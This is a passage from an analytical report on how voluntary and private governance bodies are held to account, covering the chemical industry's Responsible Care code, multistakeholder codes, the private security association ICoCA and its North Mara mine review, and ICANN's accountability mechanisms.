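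The same two economists found almost the opposite for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. This time their instrument was regulatory pressure over pollution, which they assumed would influence the decision to join without affecting accidents directly. That assumption may not hold, because a company under pressure to pollute less might replace old equipment that was also dangerous. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. Even that figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

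The decision rule may explain the difference, although neither study tested it. An explosion is hard to hide, and it destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production. The company suffers much of the loss whether or not a trade association acts, so even a code without penalties can help by spreading better safety methods. Pollution is harder to notice and mostly harms other people, so a company has less reason of its own to reduce it, and a code has to provide the incentive.

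### Adding inspections and expulsions

Responsible Care did change. In 2002 the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with "third-party verification" (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle). From 2005 Responsible Care required every participant to get independent certification (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). According to a federal government report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

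That criticism was possible because a law already required American factories to report their emissions. King and Lenox warn that in many industries an investigation like theirs "would be almost impossible". Academic scrutiny can therefore raise p only where companies must disclose comparable data.

Whether the threat of expulsion keeps poor performers out is harder to establish. In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to Lenox's summary, more polluting companies tended to join at least one of the programmes, while less polluting companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply, unlike the less successful ones.

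This fits the theory well, since a poor performer gains little from a label it will soon lose. But it is a correlation across only four programmes, which also differed in their industries and standards. Lenox and Nash offered expulsion as a speculative explanation. A programme that attracts clean members may also find it easier to expel a bad one.

A trade body can also rely on the state to penalize its members. American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to assess safety at one another's plants. Twice, the institute passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could carry out its own inspection, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But the institute also had other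 advantages over Responsible Care, because it had fewer members and regulation limited the competition between them.

In a 2010 study of the regulator's role, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed a much larger group, American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, from 1993 to 2003. Some of the facilities had committed to policing their own compliance, and these were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, which suggests that self-regulation works worst for the companies that most need to improve.

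Short and Toffel also found that facilities followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. This can fit the decision rule, even though a threat should make compliance more attractive, because B may differ between companies that were threatened and companies that volunteered. A company that makes a promise to escape an immediate threat may lose interest once the threat has passed, while a company that volunteers may have valued the result all along. Short and Toffel compared similar facilities, but they did not assign inspections or threats at random, so their findings are associations.

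### Forty codes with civil society at the table

Companies wrote the Responsible Care code for themselves. From the 1990s, companies and campaign groups also began to write codes together, sometimes with governments. These multistakeholder codes were supposed to be tougher because critics of industry helped to run them. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 such codes after a decade of research. The 40 ranged from Fairtrade to the code for private security companies, and more than 10,000 companies and 50 governments took part in them.

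MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began as a project at Harvard Law School, concluded that the codes were ineffective at holding companies to account or protecting people from abuse. Its findings match the four tests for a commitment beyond its maker's jurisdiction.

| Test | What MSI Integrity found |
|---|---|
| Who sees a breach? | Most codes required no unannounced audits. Of those that monitored compliance, only half published the reports online. |
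| Who may complain? | Almost a third had no complaint procedure. Of the 27 that had one, six formally offered complainants any help and seven disclosed the outcomes of particular complaints. |
| Who judges? | Boards or certification bodies handled serious breaches, often slowly. Of the codes that disclosed who governed them, 13% included affected people on the governing body, and never as a majority. |
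| What does the promiser lose? | Eighteen codes could discipline members, and 11 of these listed the members they had suspended or expelled. In the worst cases, companies left to avoid putting things right. |

The last two rows help explain why q can stay low even when campaigners sit on the board. Campaigners usually need company votes to expel a member or strengthen a rule, and they have less money and time than companies do for long negotiations. A company that disputes a finding can therefore delay a decision, and may outlast its critics.

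The review is strongest on how the codes are designed, because MSI Integrity could read the rules and count what they contained. It did not compare companies that had joined a code with similar companies that had not, so it cannot show what effect the codes had. The organisations running only five of the 20 oldest codes had directly measured, in the previous five years, how the codes affected the people they were meant to protect. This lack of evidence does not prove that the codes fail, although it is reasonable to expect organisations that advertise their codes' success to measure it.

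### Codes as a step towards law

Bennett Freeman, a former American diplomat, replied to the review in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*. He had helped create or govern four of the best-known codes, covering security at mines and oilfields, labour in clothing factories, payments for natural resources, and internet users' rights. He therefore knows in detail how they work, but also has a stake in defending them.

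Freeman argues that MSI Integrity judged the codes by a purpose they were never meant to serve. The codes' founders wanted an "initial baseline" for corporate conduct in places where governments could not or would not act, and expected law to follow where possible. Companies and campaigners who had never met had to agree on what a responsible company should do. Legislators could later draw on the agreed text and on people who knew how to apply it. Freeman concedes that a direct benefit is hard to demonstrate, especially when success means an abuse did not happen.

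MSI Integrity accepts part of this case. It considers such codes suitable for building trust, experimenting and sharing knowledge, and allows that they can help create norms and reform policy if their standards are strong enough. At least 16 of the 23 national plans that governments had published to carry out the United Nations' principles on business and human rights referred to multistakeholder codes. California's law on AI safety frameworks is a more direct example, because the state gave legal force to documents that developers were already publishing.

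A code can also delay the law it is supposed to prepare for. The chemical industry's trade association argued that self-regulation could reduce pollution more cheaply than government regulation, and Lenox describes forestalling regulation as one of the main reasons industries adopt codes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Michael Givel, who used the association's confidential documents to argue that its Responsible Care code was a publicity effort to keep regulators away. The evidence on both sides comes from individual cases, and nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the code.

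Freeman and MSI Integrity agree more on what to do about voluntary codes than on how well the codes have worked. MSI Integrity wants governments to treat a voluntary code as a warning that binding rules are missing. Freeman wants to keep the codes but use them alongside legislation, lawsuits, trade unions and pressure from investors.

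## How are private security companies held to a code where courts are weak?

One of the 40 codes that MSI Integrity reviewed covers private security companies, which guard embassies, mines and ships, often in places where the police are weak or absent. A company can be based in one country, recruit guards in a second and post them to a third. If a guard shoots a bystander there, the local courts may lack the means or the legal power to try the case. The company's home country may have stronger courts, but the witnesses and most of the evidence are far away.

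In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, working for the US State Department, shot dead 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. The former occupation authority had given foreign contractors immunity from Iraqi law, so Iraqi courts could not try the guards. An American jury convicted four of them in 2014, and President Trump pardoned all four in 2020.

### From the Montreux Document to ICoCA

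In 2008, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document after talks started by Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The document restates states' existing duties under international law when they hire a security company, or when one works or is based on their territory. It also recommends good practices, such as checking a company's record before giving it a contract. But it is not a treaty and does not bind companies.

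In 2010, private security companies began signing the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. They promised to respect human rights, limit their use of force and give people a fair way to complain. In paragraph 20, they also agreed not to knowingly take a contract that would "directly and materially conflict" with the code or the law. At first, no organisation existed to check whether they kept these promises.

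In 2013, companies, governments and civil society groups set up the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), a non-profit body under Swiss law, based in Geneva. Its power over security companies comes from their decision to join, because it does not have a state's jurisdiction over them.

### Why no group can decide alone

*The Articles of Association* sets out ICoCA's powers and procedures. ICoCA's members form three "pillars": companies, civil society organisations and governments. Each pillar elects four of the twelve directors, and only members of that pillar can vote to dismiss them. Civil society members must be independent of the other two pillars, and ICoCA judges their independence partly by who funds them.

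A board decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each pillar. If all four civil society directors and all four government directors voted to suspend a company but no company director did, the suspension would fail despite having eight votes. It would pass with six of those votes and two from company directors.

Three directors from any one pillar can block a decision. This keeps companies and governments from outvoting civil society, but it also gives the industry a veto over penalties for its own members. An empty seat makes blocking easier. At the end of October 2025, one government seat was vacant, so any two of the three remaining government directors could have blocked a decision. Under the articles, the board must make rules for directors with a conflict of interest. Those rules may require a director to step aside, but a decision still needs eight votes.

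Similarly, the members' assembly can amend the code only if at least two-thirds of the members present in each pillar agree. Security companies therefore cannot quietly weaken the code without the other pillars' agreement, whereas an AI developer can weaken its own safety framework alone. Campaigners who want to strengthen the code also need the support of most companies.

### Certification, monitoring and correction

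The articles set out how a company becomes a certified member and what happens if it breaks the code:

1. The company shows that it holds a certificate under a standard that ICoCA recognises, such as ISO 18788, an international standard for managing security operations. It also gives ICoCA any further information the board requires about its effect on human rights, and publicly declares that it will follow the code.
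2. ICoCA certifies the company for three years. Certification covers its systems and policies and confirms that it is undergoing monitoring, including in the field.
3. The company assesses its own performance in writing, and ICoCA's staff also gather information from public and other sources. Confidentiality rules cover the self-assessment.
4. If the information points to a problem, the executive director can start a field review, in which staff visit the place where the company works. Any member, including a civil society group, can ask for one, but the board can stop it.
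5. The executive director refers alleged breaches to the board, which can offer advice. If the board decides that the company must correct something, it sets a deadline.
6. If the company misses the deadline or acts in bad faith, the board must begin suspension proceedings.

The last step can happen only if the board has first decided that a correction was necessary, and three company directors could prevent that decision. After consulting those involved, the board may publish the outcome of a review, but it does not have to.

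### Following one complaint

Suppose a guard from a member company breaks a farmer's arm at the gate of a mine, and the farmer complains to ICoCA. Article 13 of the association's rules sets out the procedure for handling the complaint.

When someone complains about a private security company, staff at the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) first check that the person describes specific conduct that would breach the code and says it harmed them. A campaign group can complain on that person's behalf, but not about the company's behaviour in general. If the complaint qualifies, the staff tell the person about fair procedures that might give them a remedy, which may include the company's own complaints office. The staff can help the person reach that office but must stay neutral.

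The company's office offers her nothing, so she tells ICoCA that the company's complaints procedure is unfair. ICoCA's staff then review whether the company handles complaints properly, not whether its guard broke her arm. After hearing from the staff, the board can suggest another procedure, propose mediation or recommend that the company correct its procedure by a deadline.

ICoCA cannot make the company pay for the farmer's treatment, because under Article 13 it "shall not impose a specific award on the parties". If the company refuses to cooperate, the board must act and can suspend or expel it. Expulsion might cost the company far more than her medical bills, but she would receive none of that money. If the company makes reasonable corrections, the board can treat her complaint as resolved.

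The process still has some advantages over a lawsuit. The farmer does not have to persuade a court that it has jurisdiction over a foreign company, and ICoCA must take any fear of reprisal into account. She can also sue without automatically stopping ICoCA's process. The process may help her most if the company wants to keep its membership and she has a realistic way to get compensation elsewhere.

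### Nine complaints and no terminations

ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) covers the year to 31 October 2025.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Security companies in ICoCA | 177, with operations in 106 territories |
| Certified members | 85 |
| Transitional members | 22 |
| Affiliates | 70 |
| Complaints accepted for filing | 9 |
| Complaints rejected because they did not concern a security company | 9 |
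| Active compliance concerns | 7 |
| Memberships terminated | 0 |
| Budget | CHF 2.02 million in 2024, CHF 1.89 million in 2025 |

Fewer than half of the companies in ICoCA were certified, so being in ICoCA does not by itself mean that a company has passed full certification. ICoCA's company membership has grown by nearly 18% a year since 2022, and 34 companies joined in the latest year.

The absence of terminations may mean that members behave well. Companies that volunteer for outside checks may be more careful than average, and nine complaints is a small number for companies working in 106 territories. But people can complain only if they know that ICoCA exists and that the guard's employer belongs to it, and a villager injured near a remote mine may not know either of these things.

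Companies may also have corrected problems privately. ICoCA's rules favour advice and deadlines before suspension, and the seven active concerns show that it had not cleared every member. A company that retrains its guards after a warning does not appear among the terminations, though the people its guards deal with would benefit. Outsiders cannot confirm whether this happened, because the report does not name the companies or explain the concerns.

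A less favourable explanation is that ICoCA rarely finds serious breaches or is reluctant to punish them. It had no more than ten full-time employees in 2024. That year, it received CHF 682,345 from companies in dues and joining fees, about 39% of its revenue. It spent CHF 265,540 more than it received and ended the year with reserves of CHF 236,313, too little to cover another deficit of that size. The average company pays only a few thousand francs a year, so ICoCA could afford to lose one offender, but it would lose more if strict enforcement discouraged many others from joining.

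These figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The report does not count suspensions or resignations, and it does not list terminations or their grounds for earlier years. A company can also leave for reasons unrelated to misconduct. One former member, Chenega Patriot Group, no longer provides security services.

Researchers could check the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme against public emissions data, but private security has no comparable register of injuries. ICoCA has said it plans to expand its public reporting on monitoring and complaints. If it published the grounds and outcome of each case, even without names, outsiders could at least see whether complaints led to changes.

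### What ICoCA examined at North Mara

North Mara is a gold mine in northern Tanzania. Barrick, a Canadian mining company, owns 84% of it and the Tanzanian government owns the rest. Some villagers enter the site to search the waste rock for gold, and over many years people have died in clashes with security forces. Tanzanian police guard the mine, as do private guards from SGA Tanzania, part of the ICoCA-certified SGA Security Group.

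In April 2024, three UN working groups and three UN special rapporteurs, all independent human rights experts, sent Barrick a joint letter about allegations they had received of killings, torture, arbitrary detention and sexual abuse. Engineering News' *Allegations of human rights abuses 'unfounded', Barrick Gold tells UNHRC* reports that the letter concerned both security forces and private contractors. The letter mentioned 12 deaths during operations by security forces assigned to the mine, and six of those deaths had allegedly resulted from Barrick's operations.

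Barrick (2024) replied that the letter was full of misconceptions and inaccuracies, that the experts had not first raised their concerns with the company or the Tanzanian authorities, and that SGA's guards were unarmed. Barrick asked Tanzania's human rights commission to investigate. In July the commission reported deaths and injuries in clashes between police protecting the mine and young people who had entered it.

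ICoCA's staff visited the mine from 11 to 13 December 2024 to check whether SGA was following the code, and whether paragraph 20 allowed it to work there at all. They had already interviewed civil society organisations that knew the area. During the visit they spoke to guards, managers, police and community representatives.

ICoCA's *Summary Report of Field-Based Review* (2024) cleared SGA on both points. The reviewers found "no credible evidence" implicating the company in human rights abuses, and noted that the UN experts' specific allegations against it were unclear. SGA's guards carried no firearms or batons, and company policy told them to disengage from confrontations. If intruders ignored their instructions or threatened violence, the guards called the police, who took over. The reviewers also said that Barrick's relations with the local community appeared to be improving. Mine staff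 could mix freely in the town, which had not been possible a few years earlier.

### The police outside the review

ICoCA reviewed only private security and how it fitted into Barrick's wider arrangements. It did not investigate the police, although most published allegations concerned police violence. Human Rights Watch, in *Tanzania* (2024), linked police guarding the mine to at least six killings since February of that year. Coumans (2024), in *Reported Violence against Indigenous Kuria by Mine Police*, collected 28 cases from 2023 and 2024 for the campaign group MiningWatch Canada. Some of the alleged victims had been looking for gold, but many were reportedly bystanders on nearby roads or in hamlets police had raided. Two were schoolchildren, who survived serious injuries.

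Barrick denies responsibility for the actions of the police at the mine and rejects the term "mine police". But the mine has had written agreements with the Tanzanian police since at least 2010, and Coumans notes that these include financial support. RAID (2022), a British group that investigates companies, described the officers as "engaged to provide security" at the mine. It reported that they had killed at least four people and seriously injured seven since Barrick took control in September 2019.

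These groups wrote before ICoCA's visit and were criticising the police and the mine, not the review. Their evidence does not contradict the finding that SGA's own guards behaved properly, but it makes the finding on paragraph 20 harder to assess. SGA's guards hand some confrontations over to the police, so whether the company's contract conflicts with human rights law may depend on what the police do next. ICoCA could answer that the paragraph covers only a "direct" conflict, and that the police have their own chain of command. But without investigating the police, it could not establish how often a call from SGA ended in violence.

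According to the law firm Leigh Day's account of a 2025 event, ICoCA argued that multinational companies often make the mistake of treating public and private security separately. Mr Merket of the research group IPIS warned at the same event of a "perverse incentive" for companies to rely on the police in order to distance themselves from allegations of abuse. A strict code for private guards could strengthen that incentive if a mine can satisfy the code by leaving the use of force to the police.

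Villagers also have no way to check whether ICoCA's advice made a difference. ICoCA gave its detailed report and recommendations to SGA and Barrick, and published only a summary. In its announcement, *Due Diligence for Responsible Security in Tanzania* (2025), ICoCA thanked Barrick for hosting the visit. Barrick is an ICoCA observer, which gives it access to the association's work but no vote. ICoCA would have struggled to inspect the site without the mine's cooperation, so this contact does not prove bias. But outsiders have to trust a review whose full evidence they cannot see. ICoCA has agreed to visit again to document the steps that Barrick and SGA are taking.

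### From guards to courts and gold certifiers

Other people from the area have sued in foreign courts. Barrick's subsidiaries settled two cases in England, with 13 claimants in 2015 and 14 in 2024. In Canada, where Barrick is based, 29 claimants sued the parent company in Ontario. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Ontario's appeal court ruled against them in April 2026. The court considered Tanzania the more appropriate place for the case and did not examine the alleged killings, shootings and torture. The claimants' lawyers said they would go to the Supreme Court of Canada.

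A separate case in London concerns whether a certifier can be liable. The London Bullion Market Association (LBMA), which oversees the city's gold market, runs a certification scheme for "responsible" gold. Human Rights Watch's *UK Trial Challenges Gold Industry's 'Responsible Gold' Certification* (2026) describes a claim by the families of two 23-year-old men shot dead at North Mara in 2019. Claims Journal's *Gold Body Accused of Enabling Deaths at Tanzanian Gold Mine* (2026) reports the accusation that the scheme acted as a "thick smokescreen" for abuses.

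According to Leigh Day's *New allegations of killing and torture by security forces* (2026), the families argue that a certifier owes a duty of care to people harmed in the supply chains it certifies. Leigh Day represents them and 30 other claimants whose cases are on hold. The families say buyers relied on the LBMA instead of making their own enquiries. The LBMA denies liability because it does not accredit mines, has no staff in Tanzania and does not control North Mara. RAID's *‘Responsible gold’ on trial* (2026) reports that the High Court heard closing arguments on 25 and 26 November 2026.

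The LBMA certifies gold, while ICoCA certifies security companies, so a victory for the families would not automatically make ICoCA liable for a poor review. But it could encourage similar claims against other certifiers, which might then investigate more thoroughly or certify fewer companies in dangerous places.

### Customers who require membership

Expulsion from ICoCA hurts a company most when its customers insist on membership. In club theory terms, their demand makes the label valuable enough that losing it matters. Governments can add to its value both as regulators and as customers. Since 2015, Swiss law has required companies based in Switzerland to sign up to the code if they provide security services abroad.

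The US State Department requires companies that want to protect American diplomats under its Worldwide Protective Services programme to provide a letter from ICoCA showing that they are members in good standing, with no suspension or termination. The requirement also covers subcontractors that provide security. A company that lost its membership could become ineligible for work under a contract that runs from 2021 to 2031.

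In a case study prepared for ICoCA, Anyssa Boyer attributes four companies' failure to win renewed contracts to their lack of ICoCA certification or affiliation. Some of the companies that did win contracts were not members when the State Department hired them, but Boyer thinks they probably joined later to meet their obligations. The requirement seems to have attracted members even though the department did not apply it consistently from the start.

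Private customers can make the same demand. ICoCA had 82 observers in 2025, including multinational companies that hire many guards. A working group of customers meets every quarter, and ICoCA says more customers are making certification part of their purchasing rules. It also acknowledges that serious problems remain when customers put cost before quality. A security company that pays for training and audits may lose a contract to a cheaper competitor unless the customer requires both to meet the code.

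Customers are less effective at enforcing a code when they benefit from the abuse or can have someone else carry it out. A mining company could dismiss a contractor whose guards beat trespassers and then ask the police to remove trespassers. The company would have enforced the code against the contractor, but trespassers would be no safer if the police beat them too.

### The American position in 2026

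The United States has been a large customer of private security companies and a funder of ICoCA. At the end of October 2025 it was one of ICoCA's eight member governments. An American official sat on the board, with a term running to 2027, and on the committee that deals with certification, monitoring and complaints. But American funding fell from CHF 200,762 in 2023 to CHF 108,167 in 2024, and ICoCA did not name the United States among its funders for 2025.

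In January 2026, Trump ordered American withdrawal from 66 international bodies. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), does not list ICoCA but says his review is continuing. The following month, ICoCA (2026) described Belize as its ninth member government, a total consistent with the United States still being a member. Panama has also joined, according to ICoCA's *Shaping Private Security Governance in the Americas* (2026).

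A government's membership in ICoCA is separate from its decisions about which security companies to hire. The United States could leave ICoCA and still require the companies that guard its diplomats to belong, or it could remain a member and stop checking those companies' letters. The State Department's contracts give companies a reason to stay in good standing, and ICoCA would find that harder to replace than a contribution of CHF 108,167.

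## Who can overrule ICANN, which manages internet names worldwide without a treaty?

A company that registers .com names for the public needs a contract with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), whereas a security company can leave ICoCA and still find customers who do not ask about membership. ICANN is a California non-profit that has coordinated the internet's names and numerical addresses since 1998. ICANN (2023) describes itself as overseeing the technical side of the naming system "on behalf of the Internet community", which now includes most of humanity, though no treaty gives it authority over any of those people.

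### How ICANN reaches people who never dealt with it

Every web address ends in a top-level domain, such as .com, .org or .africa. To find wikipedia.org, a computer needs to look up who keeps the records for .org. ICANN manages the root zone, a short master file that gives this information for every top-level domain. Anyone can publish a rival file, but hardly any computers would consult it, so almost nobody could find a website whose top-level domain was listed only there.

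ICANN turns this control into rules through a chain of contracts:

1. A registry keeps the records for a top-level domain. Verisign, an American company, does this for .com under a contract with ICANN.
2. A registrar, such as GoDaddy, registers names for customers. It needs accreditation from ICANN, which is another contract.
3. The customer accepts the registrar's terms, including some that ICANN requires. If a trademark owner claims the name, for example, the customer must go through a set dispute procedure and can lose it.

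A shopkeeper in Lima with a .com address has to follow some of ICANN's rules, although she has never dealt with ICANN and Peru has signed no treaty about it. ICANN has less control over two-letter country domains such as Peru's .pe. Many of their operators have only loose agreements with ICANN and set most of their own policies.

### Oversight by one government

Until 2016, the US Department of Commerce approved changes to the root zone. It also contracted ICANN to do the central record-keeping, known as the IANA functions, and could award that contract to someone else. Lawfare notes that the government seldom used its power to review changes. The contract, however, gave it leverage over ICANN. In March 2012, the department declared that no bidder for the next contract had met its requirements, which included stricter rules on conflicts of interest. ICANN had to bid again, and won in July.

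The US Commerce Department could take away ICANN's work, but the department answered to American voters. Other governments had long objected to this, and they objected more strongly after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014, the department said it would give up its role, provided that no government or group of governments replaced it. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it the day before the department's contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016.

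### The Empowered Community

ICANN has no legal members who could vote out its directors. Before the handover, a working group of registries, registrars, users and governments spent two years designing a substitute, the Empowered Community. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* explains that it is a separate non-profit association under California law whose only purpose is to exercise the powers listed in ICANN's bylaws. It formally appoints every director except the president, although other parts of ICANN choose the candidates. It can also take ICANN to court.

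Five bodies within ICANN make the association's decisions, with one voice each:

- the Address Supporting Organization, for the regional registries that distribute numerical addresses;
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization, for operators of country domains;
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization, for registries, registrars and others concerned with domains such as .com;
- the At-Large Advisory Committee, for individual internet users;
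- the Governmental Advisory Committee, for governments.

| Power | Support needed | Record by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve changes to the most protected bylaws | Three bodies, with no more than one against | Used several times, most recently in July 2026 |
| Reject an ordinary change to the bylaws | Usually three, with no more than one against | A petition failed in June 2026 |
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | Four, with no more than one against | No recorded rejection |
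| Remove a single director | Depends on which body chose the director | No recorded removal |
| Recall the whole board except the president | Four, with no more than one against | No recorded recall |

The community also has a right to inspect ICANN's records and can start a formal review of a board decision. ICANN cannot sell substantially all of its assets without the community's approval.

The approval process starts with a proposal from ICANN's board. ICANN (2026) described the process at a public forum in Seville in June, held on a proposed change concerning committees that monitor its technical work. After the forum, each body had 21 days to support the change, object or abstain, and silence counted as abstention. Four bodies supported it and the governments abstained. If only two had supported it, the change would have failed even though the board had already approved it.

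Blocking a board decision is harder. Suppose an internet user in Ghana thinks a bylaw change is harmful. She has 21 days to persuade one of the five bodies to adopt her petition, under that body's own rules. That body then has about a week to get another of the five to support it. If none does, the petition ends without a forum or a vote.

ICANN's bylaws require regular outside reviews of matters such as its accountability and transparency. CircleID's *ICANN Is Broken* argues that the fourth accountability review has been overdue since December 2023. In May 2026 the board approved a bylaw change to create what the NRO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) calls "a temporary pause and reset mechanism" for such reviews. ICANN's At-Large Advisory Committee petitioned on 1 June to block the change. According to the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination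 Notice* (2026), no other body had supported the petition by the 9 June deadline.

A year earlier, the committee had asked the community to challenge the delay itself, and again no other body supported it. The country-code body shared its concern but thought the review system needed rethinking before another review began, so the outcome may reflect an honest disagreement about the remedy. Requiring a coalition also stops a single interest group, such as the registrars, from blocking a budget it dislikes. Even so, ICANN's board was able to postpone scrutiny of its own accountability when only one of the five bodies formally opposed the delay.

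The reviews may return in another form. A working group has proposed reviewing ICANN's accountability every five years and its whole structure every fifteen. Comments on the group's second draft are open until 22 December 2026, according to Domain Brief's *Eine ICANN-Arbeitsgruppe will die Überprüfungen auf zwei feste Formate reduzieren*.

Some of the Empowered Community's influence may be invisible, since nobody can count the plans the board dropped because it expected a rejection. Avri Doria, a former ICANN director, said at the Seville forum that she had taken part in several unsuccessful appeals to the community but was still glad the mechanism existed.

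### Independent review: three wins, one domain

A company or person harmed by ICANN can go to the Independent Review Process without the support of any of the five bodies. The claimant must show that an ICANN action or failure to act "materially and adversely affected" it. A panel of arbitrators, usually three, then decides only whether ICANN broke its own articles of incorporation or bylaws, not whether its decision was wise.

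Since 2016 ICANN has agreed to treat a panel's decision as binding, and a court can enforce it. But the panel's main power is to declare that ICANN broke its rules. It can recommend that ICANN put a decision on hold, but it normally leaves the board to decide what to do next. Claimants have won three prominent cases over new top-level domains, but only one claimant got the domain it wanted.

| Domain | Complaint | Ruling against ICANN | Outcome |
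|---|---|---|---|
| .africa | October 2013 | July 2015 | A rival applicant received it in February 2017 |
| .amazon | March 2016 | July 2017 | The board let Amazon's application go ahead in May 2019 |
| .web | November 2018 | May 2021 | Verisign received it in July 2026, after a private settlement |

DotConnectAfrica, a trust that had applied to run .africa, complained after ICANN accepted governments' advice to reject its application. The panel found that ICANN had broken its rules and recommended that it resume evaluating the application. ICANN did so, then rejected the trust again because too few African governments supported it.

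The trust, DotConnectAfrica, sued ICANN in California but lost because of an argument it had used successfully in the earlier review. Applicants for new domains had to promise not to sue ICANN. During the review, the trust had argued that this promise left it nowhere else to go, so the panel's decision must be binding, and the panel agreed. The California courts ruled in 2019, and again on appeal in 2021, that the trust could not win one case by saying it had no right to sue and then bring a lawsuit. CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, written from the claimant's side, complains that the trust's evidence of misconduct by ICANN's staff never reached a trial.

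Brazil and Peru objected to Amazon's application for .amazon, arguing that the name belonged to a region and its people. The Governmental Advisory Committee advised ICANN to reject the application, and the board did so in 2014. A majority of the review panel held that the board should have judged for itself whether there was a good public policy reason to reject the application, instead of deferring to the governments. ICANN then spent almost two years seeking a compromise between the company and the countries of the Amazon basin. The two sides did not agree, and the board let the application proceed.

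The panel had enforced a useful rule that ICANN's board must make its own decisions and give reasons for them. But the review helped one of the world's richest companies win against governments that represent the people of the Amazon. Both sides can have a fair claim under a promise to serve the whole internet community, and a panel that checks only ICANN's procedures does not have to choose between them.

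The longest dispute was over the .web domain, which seven applicants sought in 2012. Nu Dotco won it at auction in 2016 with a bid of $135 million, and it later emerged that Verisign had supplied the money. Dechert, the law firm for the runner-up, Afilias, says many considered .web the domain best placed to compete with Verisign's own .com. Afilias argued that the secret arrangement broke the auction rules and that ICANN had failed to deal with its complaints.

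In May 2021 the panel ruled unanimously that ICANN had violated its commitments to fairness and transparency. Domain Incite's *web ruling hands Afilias a chance, Verisign a problem* reports that the ruling left ICANN with a large legal bill but did not settle the central question of whether the auction was legitimate. The ruling became final in December 2021, when the panel denied a further challenge from Afilias. ICANN took another 16 months to decide that Nu Dotco had not broken the rules.

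Afilias's successor, Altanovo, began a new challenge less than 24 hours after ICANN posted that decision. CircleID's *Will Altanovo's Maneuvering Continue to Delay* (2023), which puts Verisign's side, calls it "baseless procedural maneuvering". The challenge ended only when the companies settled. Verisign (2026) announced in July that it had received .web and that the details were confidential. Murphy (2026), in *web could be a huge payday for Verisign*, infers that Verisign paid Altanovo to withdraw. Registration is due to open on 10 December 2026, first to trademark holders, more than fourteen years after the applications for .web.

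Critics can fairly say that a ruling without a remedy does little for the winner. CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* warns applicants in ICANN's 2026 round of new domains that earlier claimants won rulings and "still walked away empty-handed". One reason for limiting arbitrators' powers is that if they awarded domains, they would be doing ICANN's job with less technical knowledge and no responsibility for the result. A deadline for ICANN's next decision would avoid that problem, and would have spared the .web applicants some of the delay.

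### The California official who opposed the .org sale

The non-profit Public Interest Registry runs .org, the domain used by charities and campaign groups around the world. In November 2019 its parent, the Internet Society, agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. A few months earlier, ICANN had removed the cap on the registry's prices for more than ten million .org names. Charities feared that a profit-seeking owner would raise prices or give in more easily to governments that wanted a critic's website taken down.

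The sale needed ICANN's consent under the registry's contract. None of the Empowered Community's powers covered that decision, so its five bodies could not have vetoed the sale even if all of them had opposed it. The charities had no contract with ICANN and could only write letters and protest, which they did.

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had more leverage. His office supervises non-profits in the state, a power that also gave it a say in OpenAI's restructuring. In January 2020 he asked ICANN for documents about the sale. On 15 April he wrote to urge it to refuse consent, citing the secrecy around Ethos Capital and the debt the deal would place on the registry, and said his office would take whatever action was necessary. ICANN had been due to decide within days but postponed the decision, and on 30 April its board refused consent.

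The timing suggests that the letter mattered but doesn't prove it. ICANN's board gave its own reasons, including the registry's change from a public-interest body to one with duties to investors, and $360 million of debt that would not have benefited .org. Charities, American legislators and UN human rights experts had also been pressing ICANN for months. Still, one local official may be the most effective check on a global institution. Of these critics, only Becerra could demand ICANN's records and take it to court over its duties as a charity, and he didn't need any other body's agreement to judge its conduct or seek a penalty.

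But Becerra represented Californians. A charity in Nairobi with a .org address could not vote for him, and he had no duty to consult it. In this case, both wanted .org to stay affordable and in non-profit hands. On another question, such as whether ICANN should apply a Californian rule that other countries reject, the same office could impose California's preference on everyone.

ICANN's articles of incorporation commit it to the global public interest, so when California's attorney general holds it to its charitable purpose, he is also enforcing a promise made to people outside the state. But he decides when to enforce it, and people in other countries cannot compel him to act.

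Others can also challenge ICANN in California's courts. Law360's *Verisign, ICANN Accused Of Locking In .Com Monopoly* reports that consumers sued Verisign and ICANN in federal court there in September 2026, alleging that a financial arrangement between the two protects Verisign's control of .com.

### Removing a registrar

ICANN can also impose penalties, most directly on registrars. Its compliance staff first raise a suspected breach privately with the registrar. If the registrar does not fix the problem, ICANN publishes a formal notice, normally giving it 21 days to comply. After that, ICANN can suspend or end the registrar's accreditation, which stops it from registering .com names in its own right.

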